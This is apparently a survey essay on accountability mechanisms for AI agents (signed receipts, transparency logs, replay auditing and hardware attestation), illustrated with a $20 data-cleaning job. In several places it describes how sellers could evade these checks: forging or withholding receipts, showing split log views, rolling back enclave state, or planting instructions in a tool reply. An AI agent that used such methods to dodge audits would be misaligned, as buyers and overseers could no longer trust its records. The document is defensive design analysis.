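A proxy is a separate program that passes messages between an agent and its tools. If the proxy holds the signing key, a confused or hijacked agent cannot forge receipts by itself. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines a receipt format for this arrangement, called Acta, meant mainly for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) describes a similar design in which the software that enforces policy beside the agent holds the key.

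An Acta decision receipt records whether the proxy allowed an action, refused it, limited its rate or held it for human approval. Farley warns that an "allow" receipt shows only that the proxy permitted the action. If the proxy let the seller call the postcode directory, the call might still have failed, or the seller might never have made it. An operator who wants to prove that the call ran needs to issue another receipt afterwards.

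The proxy can add supporting evidence to a receipt, such as a statement that a named company confirmed the seller's right to use the data. The operator writes that statement too, including the company's name and the identifier of its key. Farley therefore tells verifiers to count it as independent evidence only if the company signed it, the signature is valid, and the verifier obtained the company's key from somewhere other than the receipt. The verifier must also have reason to believe that the operator doesn't control the company, because otherwise the operator could create a second key and use it to support its own claims.

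Even a genuine statement from the company may be unrelated to the job. The company's signature does not cover the rest of the receipt, so an operator can attach the same statement to many receipts. The buyer has to judge whether the statement applies to this dataset and is recent enough.

Sahu also states that anyone who obtains the signing key can produce a well-formed history of events that never happened, and that actions the signer never recorded leave no trace. The buyer's confidence therefore depends on who operates the proxy. If the seller's owner runs it at home, the receipt is only the seller's own claim. A large hosting company with thousands of other customers would probably have less reason to lie for one $20 seller, but the buyer is then relying on the hosting company's reputation.

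### Receipts signed by both sides

Neither side can invent a record alone if both must sign it. XAIP, described in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), supports signatures from both sides. In the $20 job, the seller would create a record with both parties' identifiers, the name of the task, hashes of the raw and clean files, the time taken, and whether the job succeeded. The seller would sign the record and send it to the buyer, and the buyer's software could then sign exactly the same record without revealing its private key.

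In the June 2026 revision, xkumakichi says the buyer's signature shows that the buyer accepts the record as a description of what it delegated, but not that it recomputed the hashes or checked the result, unless the two sides agreed on such checks. The seller also decides what counts as success. A buyer whose software signs automatically could endorse an untouched file.

The buyer may also refuse to sign, and the seller then publishes the receipt with only its own signature. This brings back the selective receipt problem, because a buyer can take the clean file and then withhold its signature. A later buyer cannot tell from this receipt whether the first buyer was dishonest, the work was bad, or the job never existed. XAIP has no third party like Zhou and Gollmann's to force the exchange.

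One owner may also run both the seller and a fake buyer, in which case the two signatures come from Sybil identities. xkumakichi therefore treats the signatures as independent only to the extent that different people control the keys. A genuine record can also mislead, because the signed part includes the task's name but not the version of the tool that performed it. A seller could collect good receipts with a careful cleaning program and then replace it with a worse one under the same name.

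*Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026) describes a scheme that starts earlier in the exchange. The organisation requesting an action signs the request and its main terms, and the organisation performing it checks the request against fixed rules. This is meant to replace "my-log-versus-your-log" disputes. For the $20 job, the signed request would show whether the buyer had asked the seller to fill in missing postcodes or only to remove duplicates. An evaluator needs to know this before deciding whether the seller did the job.

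### The status of the IETF drafts

None of these drafts is an IETF standard. Individuals can submit Internet-Drafts without the organisation's endorsement, and a draft lapses within six months unless its author updates it. The IETF's records list XAIP and AgentLedger as individual drafts not on any track to formal publication. Each of the four main proposals is labelled informational in its own text.

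| Draft | Who signs | Latest revision | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acta (Farley) | A proxy between agent and tool | August 2026 | 2 March 2027 |
| Agent Action Receipts (Sahu) | Policy software beside the agent | August 2026 | 17 February 2027 |
| XAIP (xkumakichi) | The agent, with an optional signature from the party that delegated the task | 2 July 2026 | 3 January 2027 |
| AgentLedger (Dembowski) | The agent | 20 April 2026 | 22 October 2026 |

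All four use Ed25519 signatures, so anyone with the right public key can check a receipt without contacting the signer. They can identify the data involved by its hash, which keeps private files out of the record. They all take the time from the signer's own clock. None requires the service that performed the action to sign, and none tests whether the work was good.

A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, so signer and verifier must arrange a receipt's fields in the same order. XAIP sorts them alphabetically, while Agent Action Receipts mostly uses a fixed order of its own, so a program built for one format will reject valid receipts in the other. A buyer dealing with many strangers would need to support several formats, or the market would have to settle on one.

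Sahu cites seven other drafts for signed or linked records of agents' actions and says that neither the signatures nor the offline checking is new. One of them, *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), builds on an existing IETF architecture for transparency records and is intended to become a standard.

Sahu reports that a commercial macOS product uses the format. Farley lists eleven implementations of Acta, but eight come from Farley's own projects. The other three are a Microsoft toolkit that reads receipts without issuing them, a policy engine from Amazon, and a public log. Neither draft offers evidence that receipts have changed how agents treat one another.

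### Sello: receipts signed by the service

Figuera moves the signing key out of the agent's surroundings altogether. In the Sello protocol, whichever service receives an agent's call signs a record of it. The purpose is to let an owner find out what an agent did without trusting the agent or its operator. If the seller in the $20 job looks up a postcode in an outside directory, the protocol runs as follows:

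1. The seller carries an access token, a signed file that authorises it to use the directory. The token contains the owner's public encryption key and a list of transparency logs.
2. The seller calls the directory and presents the token. The directory checks the token's signature and reads the owner's encryption key from it.
3. The directory answers the lookup or refuses it.
4. It then writes the body of a receipt, with an identifier derived from the token, the type of action, hashes of the request and the reply, the outcome and the time.
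5. It encrypts the body with the owner's key, so that only the owner can read it.
6. It signs the encrypted body together with a short readable header. The header identifies the directory's key, the token's hash and the log.
7. It submits the signed receipt to the log, which returns a proof that it has included the entry.
8. Later, the owner computes the token's hash and asks the logs for matching receipts. The owner's software checks each log's proof, finds the directory's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the body.

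Putting the encryption key inside the signed token protects the owner, because the seller cannot change the key without invalidating the token's signature. If the seller instead told the directory which key to use, a hijacked seller could name someone else's key, and the owner could not read the receipts.

Sello also covers the case where a service's signing key is stolen. The thief could sign false receipts and date them before the theft. The owner's software therefore rejects any receipt that the log recorded after the key was revoked, whatever date the receipt carries. False receipts recorded between the theft and the revocation still pass.

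Each receipt takes up 467 bytes, however large the request or the reply. Figuera measured a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create one and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. If the seller looked up 1,000 postcodes, the directory would need less than half a second of computing time to create the receipts, which would total less than half a megabyte. Figuera took these measurements on one Apple M2 laptop with a mock log on the same machine, so they leave out the time needed to reach a real log over the network. They show that the cryptography takes little computing time, but give little indication of the resources needed to run the whole system.

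Figuera compared Sello with seven other receipt systems and concluded that only Sello has the receiving service sign. This is slightly unfair to Signet, a project for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, because Figuera's own description of it includes a mode in which the tool's server signs its responses with its own key. Signet still lacks Sello's public log and separate encryption key for the owner.

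### What Sello misses

An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, so the owner cannot tell from an empty log whether the seller did nothing or invented the postcodes. Figuera suggests that chosen services could send regular signals to show that the recording system is still working, but has not built this. An operator might also block the signals.

A service can also lie, either by agreeing with the operator to sign for a lookup that never happened or by signing a second receipt for one that did. To catch repeats, the owner's software counts receipts as one event if they match in every important field and carry the same time to the nearest second. A service can get past this rule by changing the time on the copy. Collusion is harder when a real job would have involved several independent services, because all of them would have to agree to lie.

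A seller's owner might set up a fake directory. At the speed Figuera measured, an ordinary laptop could sign 400 false receipts in about a fifth of a second. The main obstacle to this is the registry, which determines whose keys count as belonging to real services. In the first version of Sello, the registry is a signed file that Figuera calls a stopgap.

The receipts also leak some information. Every service the seller calls sees the seller's token and can compute its hash. The postcode directory could therefore search the log and learn which other services had issued receipts for the same token, though not what the receipts contained.

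Honest services have little reason to take part. The directory would pay for the computing and manage the keys, while the benefit would go to somebody else's customer. Figuera reports that adoption in 2026 was zero, with no regulation, commercial pressure or user demand to change that. Figuera suggests that the record-keeping rules in the European Union's AI Act might eventually create demand, that payment systems might require receipts, or that customers might pay more to services that issue them, but leaves all three possibilities to future work.

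### What a stranger would need instead

Sello is designed for the agent's owner. In the $20 job, the buyer's agent is the caller and the seller is the service, so the seller would sign the record of its own delivery and encrypt it for the buyer's owner. That would help the owner check on the buyer's agent, but only the seller would be attesting to the seller's work.

Receipts from the seller's other dealings might help a new buyer, but they are encrypted and the buyer cannot read them. The seller's owner could decrypt one and show the text, but the directory signed the encrypted version, so the buyer has no simple way to confirm that the text matches. Figuera suggests encrypting receipts for a regulator as well as the owner. This would not work well for future buyers, because their identities are unknown when the directory signs.

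Farley's Acta format has an optional feature that lets a receipt's owner reveal one field without revealing the others. The signer commits to each field separately, using a hash that includes a random number. When the owner later reveals a field, a stranger can check that it is what the signer originally recorded. A seller could use this to prove the date and outcome of an earlier job without exposing the customer's name.

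The most useful receipt for a new buyer would come from an earlier buyer who had inspected the finished file. It would contain the hashes of both files and the earlier buyer's decision to accept or reject the work. The new buyer would need a reason to believe the earlier one was a real customer. A signature from a key created yesterday gives very little reason, but one from a well-known company gives some, because the company would lose business if people caught it endorsing fake jobs.

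Such receipts could help buyers trust a seller with a disposable name, provided that the signers have lasting identities. The seller could show a new buyer ten receipts from established companies, and the buyer could rely on those companies' reputations instead of the seller's.

A seller can still hold back the receipts of customers who rejected its work. Sello would not prevent this, because it files receipts by token. If the seller's owner obtained a new token after the complaint, a search under that token would find none of the earlier receipts, and nothing in the log would show a new buyer that they belonged to the same seller.

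## Logs that expose altered or missing records

A seller can hide bad receipts even when they are signed, and if it signs its own receipts, it can replace its whole history. A log can make both harder by linking the receipts, so that a change to one contradicts evidence somebody else already holds.

### Hash chains and timestamps

The simplest log is a hash chain, in which each receipt contains the hash of the one before it. If the seller edits receipt 57, its hash no longer matches the copy in receipt 58. Updating that copy changes the hash of receipt 58, so the seller has to rewrite every later receipt to hide the edit. As with AgentLedger, a seller that holds the signing key can do this, so the chain protects a buyer only if someone outside the seller's control has kept a later hash to compare.

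Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, used a chain of certificates to stop people from back-dating documents. Their model was the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert or remove an entry without leaving a trace. A client sends a time-stamping service the hash of a document. The service returns a signed certificate with a sequence number, the time, the client's identity, the document's hash and information from the previous certificate. After the next request arrives, the service tells the first client who sent it.

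A sceptic can ask the next client for her certificate, check that it contains the first client's hash, and continue along the chain. The service cannot back-date a document, because other clients already hold the certificates from the earlier date. It cannot post-date one either, because next week's certificate must contain hashes from requests that nobody has made yet. Haber and Stornetta could not rule out only one fraud, a fake chain longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

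Printing the latest hash in a newspaper defeats a fake chain, because the service cannot change copies that readers already have. The company Surety has used the scheme since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes photographs of Haber in 2018 with the current hash in the *New York Times*. In *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta write that their scheme's security depends on two things, the hash function and the reliable availability of certain hash values.

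A timestamp shows that a receipt existed by a certain date, but not that its contents are true. An owner cannot backdate a new agent's log entries, however, so buyers can tell which names are new. An owner could still register many names and use them years later, so a buyer should look for a record of old dealings and not just an old key.

### Merkle trees

A long hash chain is slow to check. To connect the first of about a million receipts to the newest hash, a buyer needs a hash for every receipt in between, or about 34 megabytes. A Merkle tree reduces this to less than a kilobyte. To build the tree, the log hashes each receipt, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. It then signs a statement of the root and the number of entries, called a tree head.

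Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven entries, shown here as receipts 1 to 7:

```
               root
            /        \
          k            l
        /   \        /   \
       g     h      i     j
      / \   / \    / \    |
     a   b c   d  e   f   |
     |   | |   |  |   |   |
     1   2 3   4  5   6   7
```

An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the tree. For receipt 4, the log supplies the hashes c, g and l. The buyer hashes the receipt to get d, combines c and d to get h, combines g and h to get k, and combines k and l to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, receipt 4 is in the log.

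A log with 2^20 (1,048,576) entries has 20 levels of pairing, so an inclusion proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof.

Before hashing, the log puts one fixed byte in front of each receipt and a different fixed byte in front of each pair of hashes. Otherwise, someone could join two hashes from inside the tree and pass them off as a receipt.

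A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose a buyer saved the root when the log had six receipts, and it now has seven. The log supplies hash k for the first four receipts, i for the next two and j for the seventh. The buyer checks that k and i combine to give the old root, then combines i and j to get l and checks that k and l give the new root. If the log had altered receipt 2 in the meantime, k would have changed, and no single value of k would fit both roots. For a log of 2^20 entries, a consistency proof contains at most 21 hashes.

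*Execution receipts for AI agents*, a proposal on an Ethereum discussion forum, would collect the receipts from an agent's session in a Merkle tree and put only the root on a blockchain. Anyone who received a receipt could check it against the root, while the agent's private files stayed off the blockchain. But whoever builds the tree decides which receipts to include, and the proposal provides no way to detect omitted receipts.

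### When a log shows different histories

A log can pass all these checks even if its operator deceives readers by keeping two trees. Suppose the buyer in the $20 job pays, gets the file back untouched and submits a signed complaint. The operator could show that buyer a tree that contains the complaint and show every later buyer a tree without it. Both trees would only grow, and both would produce valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party because their specification does not include a way to detect these split views.

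Readers of the two trees can detect the fraud by comparing tree heads. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the log signed two conflicting versions of its records. If the heads have different numbers of entries, the log cannot produce a valid consistency proof between them.

Readers who don't know each other rarely compare the tree heads they receive, so some logs use witnesses to check them instead. A witness is an independent party that keeps the last tree head it signed and requires a consistency proof before signing the next. Readers accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it. *Notarized Agents* traces this idea to CoSi, a protocol that Syta and colleagues published in 2016.

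If readers require signatures from *q* of *n* witnesses, any two accepted heads have at least 2*q* − *n* signers in common. An honest witness will not sign two conflicting heads, so a dishonest log needs at least 2*q* − *n* corrupt witnesses to get conflicting heads accepted by different readers. When readers require three of five signatures, one corrupt witness is enough. Requiring four of five raises that to three, but then readers cannot accept new heads if two witnesses go offline.

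Witness signatures don't protect a log if one party secretly controls the witnesses, so witnesses need lasting identities even when the agents' identities are disposable. In Haber and Stornetta's second time-stamping scheme, a document's hash determines which *k* clients must sign, so someone who wants a false time-stamp has to keep altering the document until the hash selects only accomplices. If 10 percent of clients are willing to cheat and 30 must sign, this takes about 10^30 attempts. But if one owner fills the directory with Sybil identities until it controls 99 percent of them, it takes fewer than two attempts on average.

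### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind. When a browser connects to a website, it checks a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to the site. If the authority issues a certificate to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. Certificate Transparency makes such errors visible by putting certificates in public logs.

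The authority submits each certificate to a log, which returns a signed timestamp as a promise to include the certificate within a set period. Browsers can refuse certificates that lack a timestamp. Programs called monitors download every new entry and look for certificates that a website's owner did not request. Laurie and colleagues stress that the logs do not detect bad certificates themselves. Website owners have to watch for them, and can recognise them because they know which certificates they requested.

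In September 2015, Google learned that Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, had issued an unauthorised pre-certificate, a preliminary form of certificate, for google.com. According to SecurityWeek, the logs revealed the pre-certificate. Symantec then disclosed that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the five organisations affected. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, reported that Google had found several more questionable certificates in a few minutes using only the logs. A further audit by Symantec found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that had never been registered.

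Google required Symantec to log all certificates it issued from June 2016. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out how Chrome would phase out trust in Symantec's existing system. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome 65 stopped accepting certificates the system issued after 1 December 2017, and Chrome 66 stopped accepting those issued before June 2016.

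Chrome still uses this sanction. SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates* reported that Chrome would reject certificates that Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock issued after 31 July 2025 but continue to accept their older ones. Chunghwa had wrongly issued 12,911 certificates in 2024 and then resisted requests to revoke them, according to The Stack's *Untrusted Chrome to warn over certs from Taiwanese Hungarian CAs*. According to Google's testing instructions, the cutoff uses the log's timestamp, so an authority cannot avoid it by backdating a certificate.

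A certificate authority has little to sell if browsers reject its certificates, so rejection is a powerful sanction. Unlike a seller with a disposable identity, the authority cannot simply return under a new name, because browsers would not yet trust that name. In a market of agents, the closest equivalents would be the hosting companies, data services and evaluators whose signatures many buyers rely on. If a log showed that a postcode directory had signed receipts for lookups that never happened, buyers could remove the directory's key from their lists of trusted signers.

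Evidence from a log also takes time to arrive. Laurie and colleagues calculate that somebody could use a bad certificate for up to twice the log's permitted delay before auditors could see it. A software agent might complete many fraudulent jobs in that time.

### PeerReview

Certificate Transparency depends on somebody recognising a bad entry. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe a system that finds misbehaviour automatically by running a participant's program again. For the $20 job, it would work as follows:

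1. The buyer, the seller and the postcode directory each keep a hash chain of every message they send or receive.
2. When the buyer sends the raw file, it attaches a signed commitment containing the number and hash of its newest log entry. The seller's acknowledgement contains a similar commitment. Each side can now prove that the other logged the message.
3. Each side passes the other's commitments to the witnesses assigned to watch that party.
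4. A witness asks the seller for the part of its log between the oldest and newest commitments, and checks that every commitment fits on a single chain. If the seller kept one log for the buyer and another for the directory, this check fails.
5. The witness starts a trusted copy of the seller's program, called the reference implementation, from a saved state. It feeds in the recorded messages and compares the program's output with the log.
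6. If the output differs, the witness can give the log and the signed commitment to anyone as proof. If the seller does not answer, the witness marks it as suspected, and others can refuse to deal with it until it responds.

If the seller's program is an ordinary script and the seller returned the file untouched, the replay would produce a clean file and expose the fraud.

Haeberlen and colleagues state three guarantees for the system. Every correct participant eventually and permanently suspects any participant that never acknowledges a message from a correct participant. If a participant breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct participant, every correct participant eventually exposes or permanently suspects at least one of the faulty participants that passed on the effects. No correct participant ever exposes another correct participant or suspects it forever.

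These guarantees hold only if, for each participant, either it or at least one of its witnesses is honest. Messages must eventually arrive, and every program must be deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always produce the same output. Each participant also needs a key tied to a unique identity. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that without this, a participant caught cheating could escape responsibility by taking a new identity.

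Like a receipt, PeerReview cannot show that information from outside the system is true. If the postcode directory did not take part, the seller could log invented replies from it, and a replay would use them. A program can also follow its rules while defeating their purpose. For example, a user of a shared storage network can offer zero storage if the rules allow it.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested what happens when participants act on the evidence. They ran a streaming network with 100 users, who were each supposed to forward content to others. One user that refused to forward anything was exposed, and the others stopped sending it content. Another user forwarded content only when its witnesses demanded it. It still received most of the stream on time, but sent more data than if it had cooperated.

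Catching every fault takes many witnesses. If up to a tenth of 1,000 participants may be dishonest, each participant needs 100 witnesses. Accepting a 1 percent chance that somewhere in the network a participant has only dishonest witnesses reduces this to five:

ψ = ln(1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*N*)) / ln φ, rounded up

Here ψ is the number of witnesses per participant, *P* is the accepted chance of failure, *N* is the number of participants and φ is the largest fraction of them that may be dishonest. If half the participants may be dishonest, ψ rises to 17. An owner who can create unlimited Sybil identities can push φ above any value the designers assumed.

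Replay also takes substantial computing power and bandwidth. In a test with file servers that each had two witnesses and also served as witnesses for others, the number of requests each could handle fell to about a third. With five witnesses each, participants in an email network sent an average of 80.5 kilobits per second, up from 18. The seller's $2 profit on the $20 job might not pay for one complete replay. The witnesses would also see the buyer's 10,000 records, and PeerReview does not pay them for their work. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) presents a later system for networks whose members act selfishly.

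### Why language-model agents are hard to replay

Many ordinary programs become deterministic with some extra work. For example, Haeberlen and colleagues recorded the starting value of a random-number generator so that a replay would produce the same numbers. They also had to change 467 lines of the Linux kernel to make a file system deterministic.

A language-model agent's output is harder to reproduce. The model usually chooses its words partly at random, and a witness can reproduce those choices only if it knows the random numbers. Even then, a server's workload can change the order in which parallel hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. Occasionally this changes a word, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. The witness also needs the exact model, which may be a company's secret or a version that the company no longer runs.

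Different output from a replay therefore no longer proves misconduct. An honest seller's model might interpret an ambiguous date one way in the original run and another way in the replay. The witness would accuse honest sellers if it treated every difference as fraud, but tolerating differences could let a cheat take small shortcuts undetected.

One way around this is to record the model's replies as outside inputs and replay only the software around the model. PeerReview lets designers choose which parts of a system to check. If the company running the model signed its replies, a witness could confirm that the seller had delivered the file the model produced. Someone would still have to check the output itself to learn whether the model had cleaned the file well.

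### Completeness

An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that the buyer has seen every receipt. If a log holds 20 receipts for a seller and returns ten, all ten proofs will still be valid. According to *Notarized Agents*, receipts can be missed because the log's operator withholds them, the search index omits them, or the person searching overlooks a log that holds them. The index can omit receipts even when everyone is honest. For example, Rekor, the public log that Sello uses, may not support searches by the field Sello uses to group receipts.

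*Notarized Agents* proposes three remedies: signing answers as complete, scanning the whole log, and using several logs. Sequence numbers, like those in Haber and Stornetta's certificates, are a fourth remedy.

| Remedy | How it works | What a buyer may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed exhaustive answer | The log signs a statement that these are all of the seller's receipts among its first *N* entries | Receipts that never entered the log; omissions that nobody has yet exposed |
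| Full scan | The buyer or a monitor downloads every entry and recomputes the root | Receipts that never entered the log |
| Several logs | Signers send each receipt to several logs, and the buyer searches them all | Receipts that no log received; receipts that all the logs agree to hide |
| Sequence numbers | Each of the seller's receipts has the next number, so gaps show | Receipts after the last one shown; jobs without a number; jobs under another name |

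A log's operator can sign an answer that claims to list every relevant receipt but omits some. Anyone who holds an omitted receipt and its inclusion proof can then prove that the answer is false. This matters only if the operator has a reputation or a deposit to lose.

A full scan detects any omission from the tree, because the recomputed root will not match the signed one. A Sello receipt is 467 bytes, so 2^20 of them come to about 490 megabytes. That is too much to scan for one $20 job, but a monitor could scan the log once and answer questions for thousands of buyers. The buyers would have to trust the monitor or compare several. The scan also depends on witnesses to rule out a split view.

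Sequence numbers work best when buyers hold evidence of them. If a cheated buyer has a receipt numbered 57 and signed by the seller, the seller cannot reuse 57 for a different job without creating proof of fraud. But the seller could still claim that job 56 was its last, which would leave no gap in the sequence, so a new buyer also needs a recent tree head or a search of the log.

None of these remedies recovers a receipt that nobody submitted. Certificate Transparency largely avoids this problem because browsers can reject unlogged certificates, which gives owners a reason to log them. Even so, Chrome's policy is only that certificate authorities "should" log final certificates within 24 hours, as IdenTrust, one such authority, quoted it in an incident report to Mozilla in early 2026. By contrast, a seller has reason to log satisfied customers' receipts but not complaints.

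Haber and Stornetta suggested making the record part of the event. A telephone switch, for example, could connect a call only after receiving linking information from the previous one. Similarly, a buyer could withhold the $20 until a log had recorded the order. If a seller then had 100 recorded orders but only 40 recorded successes, a later buyer could see the gap and ask about the other 60. Some of those might be the fault of buyers who received a clean file and never acknowledged it.

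The count still covers only one key. If the seller did 40 honest jobs under one key and 60 frauds under another, the log would correctly show a complete record with no frauds for the first. To connect the two, a buyer would need evidence that the same owner controls both keys.

### SCITT and provenance standards

The IETF's SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) working group is standardising signed statements and the receipts that logs return for them. A common format would let a buyer's software check receipts from many logs. According to *Notarized Agents*, none of the group's own drafts covered agents' tool calls as of May 2026. Toraman's draft would extend the format to agents. The group's draft interface for logs, SCRAPI, also points towards signed exhaustive answers. But a standard format does not ensure that complaints are submitted or that statements are true.

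PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides a vocabulary for describing where data came from. In the $20 job, the parties could use PROV to record that the clean file came from the raw file and that the seller ran the cleaning with a particular postcode directory. This would help an evaluator trace a wrong postcode to its source. PROV does not prove these statements, so the parties would need to add signatures and a log.

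C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed history to a photograph, video or other file and ties the two together with a hash. If somebody alters the file without updating the history, the hash no longer matches, but anyone can remove the history entirely. Neither PROV nor C2PA makes a seller record every job, so the seller could leave a failed cleaning run out of its PROV records or attach a C2PA history only to the files it cleaned properly.

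## Hardware attestation of the code an agent runs

A log can hold every receipt for one key without connecting a seller's new name to its old one. Remote attestation avoids this by identifying the seller's program instead of its name. The processor provides the evidence, which the buyer can check before paying.

The processor needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area where a program runs isolated from the rest of the machine. A TEE encrypts the program's memory and keeps out even the operating system, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. Intel, AMD and Arm have all developed TEEs, and Amazon rents out a version called Nitro Enclaves.

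### How a buyer checks a program

The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published in 2023 as RFC 9334, names the roles. The Attester is the machine that produces information about itself, called Evidence. The Verifier appraises the Evidence and issues Attestation Results, which the Relying Party uses to decide whether to deal with the Attester. In the $20 job, the seller's machine is the Attester and the buyer is the Relying Party.

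The buyer could act as its own Verifier, but a draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* considers it unrealistic to expect every Relying Party to appraise complex Evidence. The Verifier also needs Endorsements, such as a manufacturer's statement that the hardware is genuine, and Reference Values, which specify what the Evidence should contain. For the $20 job, the process would work as follows:

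1. The buyer sends the seller a random number as a challenge. The reply must include this number, so the seller cannot reuse Evidence from a program it no longer runs.
2. The seller's hardware supplies a measurement, which is a hash it computed from the program's code when the program loaded.
3. The program creates a new pair of keys inside the TEE for this session. It gives the hardware the random number and a hash of the public key.
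4. The hardware puts the measurement, the random number and the key's hash in a report. It signs the report with an attestation key that neither the program nor the seller's owner is supposed to be able to read. Certificates link this key to the manufacturer or, for Nitro Enclaves, to Amazon.
5. The Verifier checks the signature, the certificates and the random number, then compares the measurement with the Reference Value for the cleaning program the buyer expects.
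6. If everything matches, the buyer uses the program's new public key to set up an encrypted connection and sends the raw file.

Tying the session key to the measurement stops the seller from sending the buyer Evidence from a trustworthy program while giving the buyer's file to a different one.

A measurement is useful only if someone can connect it to code that people have read. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the operator publishes the source code and commits to the measurement in a transparency log. Each client reviews the source, builds the program from it, and checks that the measurement matches. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces the same program. According to the paper, review makes a malicious author's job harder but cannot rule out a hidden flaw. The paper's own program is easy to review because it only passes messages between users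 and language models, whereas a complete data-cleaning agent would take much more work.

### Can code have a reputation?

If earlier buyers' receipts include the measurement, they can be linked to the program's hash. A seller that started this morning could then show that it runs a program that has already done 400 jobs, 392 of them satisfactorily. If the measurement covered everything that affects the seller's behaviour, buyers could spare it the 13 jobs that a newcomer does without profit. Buyers could also use a single bad receipt as a warning about every copy of the program.

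An owner can still escape a program's bad record by changing one character of the code, which gives it a new hash. But the altered program then has no record, like a seller with a new name, and buyers can give it the same unfavorable terms they give any newcomer. It cannot claim another program's good record because it cannot produce that program's measurement.

Honest developers lose their records in the same way, because every bug fix gives the code a new hash. Buyers could apply the old evidence to the new version if they trusted the developer who signed both, but they would then be relying on the developer's reputation.

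If anyone can run an open-source program with an excellent record, competition among sellers may push the price down from $20 to the $18 it costs to do the job. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, a seller that earns no profit has no future business worth protecting. The buyer would then depend entirely on the program's inability to cheat.

That inability is hard to guarantee if owners can change the program's instructions without changing its measurement. The 98 percent success rate in the example is above the 80 percent a buyer needs when it pays $20 for a dataset worth $25. But if one new owner in five tells the program to cheat, the chance of a good result falls to 0.8 × 0.98, or 78.4 percent, which is too low for the buyer to pay first. Dishonest owners also have good reason to choose a program that buyers already trust.

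Even an honest owner cannot guarantee how the program will behave. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that verifying what an agent is does not guarantee what it will do, because a model's output can vary.

The owner can also take the $20 and switch off the machine. Allen and colleagues describe a TEE as a replacement for a promise to run particular code, but a TEE does not force anyone to keep the code running. One remedy is to have the measured program control the payment and release it to the owner only after delivering the file, so that an owner who switched off the machine before then would lose the $20 too. The payment protocol A402 uses TEEs to tie payment to delivery. Attestation could also let two agents cooperate only if both are running suitable code.

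### What the measurement leaves out

The hardware measures an agent's code when the program loads, but the agent has other parts that can change. Otsuka and colleagues list its system prompt (the owner's standing instructions to the model), persona, tools and credentials.

| Part of the agent | Why the measurement may miss it | What could go wrong in the $20 job |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model | It runs on another company's servers | The company replaces it with a weaker model under the same name |
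| Prompt | The owner loads it after the measurement | The owner tells the model to clean only the first 100 records |
| Memory | It changes as the agent works | The operator restores a copy from before the buyer paid |
| Tools | They may run on other machines | A fake directory supplies invented postcodes |
| Later inputs | They arrive after the measurement | A directory's reply contains instructions to skip the dates |

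In a rollback, the operator stops a program and restarts it from an earlier copy of its memory. If the program had recorded that a buyer paid and is owed a file, the restored copy has the correct measurement but no record of the debt. Allen and colleagues also describe forks, in which the operator gives the restored program different inputs, creating two conflicting histories. Systems such as ROTE and Narrator counter these attacks by having TEEs on several machines jointly track the latest state. Blockchains can serve the same purpose, but a study that Allen and colleagues cite found that designers often integrate them incorrectly, and that correct integration may make the system much slower.

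Designers can also measure more of the agent. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a system that requires measurements of agents, models, tools and adapters (small additions that modify a model) before they can influence what runs. Each agent's messages include a cryptographic commitment to its full software configuration, so other agents can check that configuration before working with the agent.

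Running the model inside a TEE can add little to its running time. Allen and colleagues report that Nvidia's protected mode for its graphics processors added less than 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. But a seller can do this only if it has the model's weights. If a company keeps its model's weights secret, that company would have to run the model in a TEE and provide the Evidence.

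Measuring more of an agent also shortens its track record. If the hash covers the prompt, two owners with slightly different prompts have different hashes and cannot pool evidence from past jobs. A buyer might have to choose between a measurement that leaves out the prompt but has 400 past jobs behind it and a complete one that has only three.

A measurement taken when a program loads cannot cover inputs that arrive later. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) reports that attestation research has therefore moved towards checking what programs do while they run. The paper's system, AEGIS, attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. In the $20 job, a constraint could limit the seller to one postcode directory, but it would be harder to write one that determined whether the seller had interpreted every ambiguous date correctly.

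### Private code and audits tied to a hash

A seller may want to keep its code secret because the code is its main advantage over competitors. Buyers can still link past receipts to the hash of a secret program, but they cannot tell whether the program will cheat on its 500th job, or on the first job worth more than $1,000. Allen and colleagues note that attestation alone cannot show that secret code is trustworthy in any particular respect.

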